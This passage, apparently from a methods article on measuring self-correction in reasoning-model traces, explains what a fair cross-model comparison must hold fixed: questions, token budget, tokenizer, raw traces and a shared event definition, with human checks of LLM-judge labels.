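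However, in Rakotonirina and colleagues' results, wrong answers still tended to have longer traces than right ones after training, so length remained somewhat useful. But those comparisons pool different questions, so differences in difficulty may explain the gap.

### What a fair comparison must hold fixed

Models being compared should answer the same questions, several times each. Yu and colleagues found that the average number of reflection markers rose with the difficulty of the test set, so a model tested on harder questions would appear more self-critical.

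The token budget should also be the same. Nyandwi and colleagues allowed the Nemotron models 8,192 tokens per response and OLMo-3 32,768, following the recommended settings for each family. A model with a smaller budget has less room to correct itself and is more likely to run out of tokens before answering, so unfinished responses should be counted separately.

Comparing per-token rates across models requires a common tokenizer. If one model's tokenizer produces 1.35 times as many tokens from the same text, a rate of four markers per 1,000 tokens falls to about three. The evaluator can run every trace through a single tokenizer or count characters instead.

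Models can be compared by these measures only if all the traces are raw. Otherwise, one model's full trace may be compared with a summary of another's. When Nyandwi and colleagues tested leading models on GPQA-Diamond, they had only the visible responses, 31.3 percent of which contained self-correction. That figure can't be compared with the rates for open models, whose full traces they could read.

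Finally, the event needs one definition that works for every model. A search for "wait" would miss most of OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B's hesitation. An LLM judge can apply a broader definition, but Kou and colleagues found that automated judges could reverse the trends human labelers saw in how often models revised their work. People should therefore check a sample of traces from each model, without knowing which model wrote a trace or whether its answer was right.
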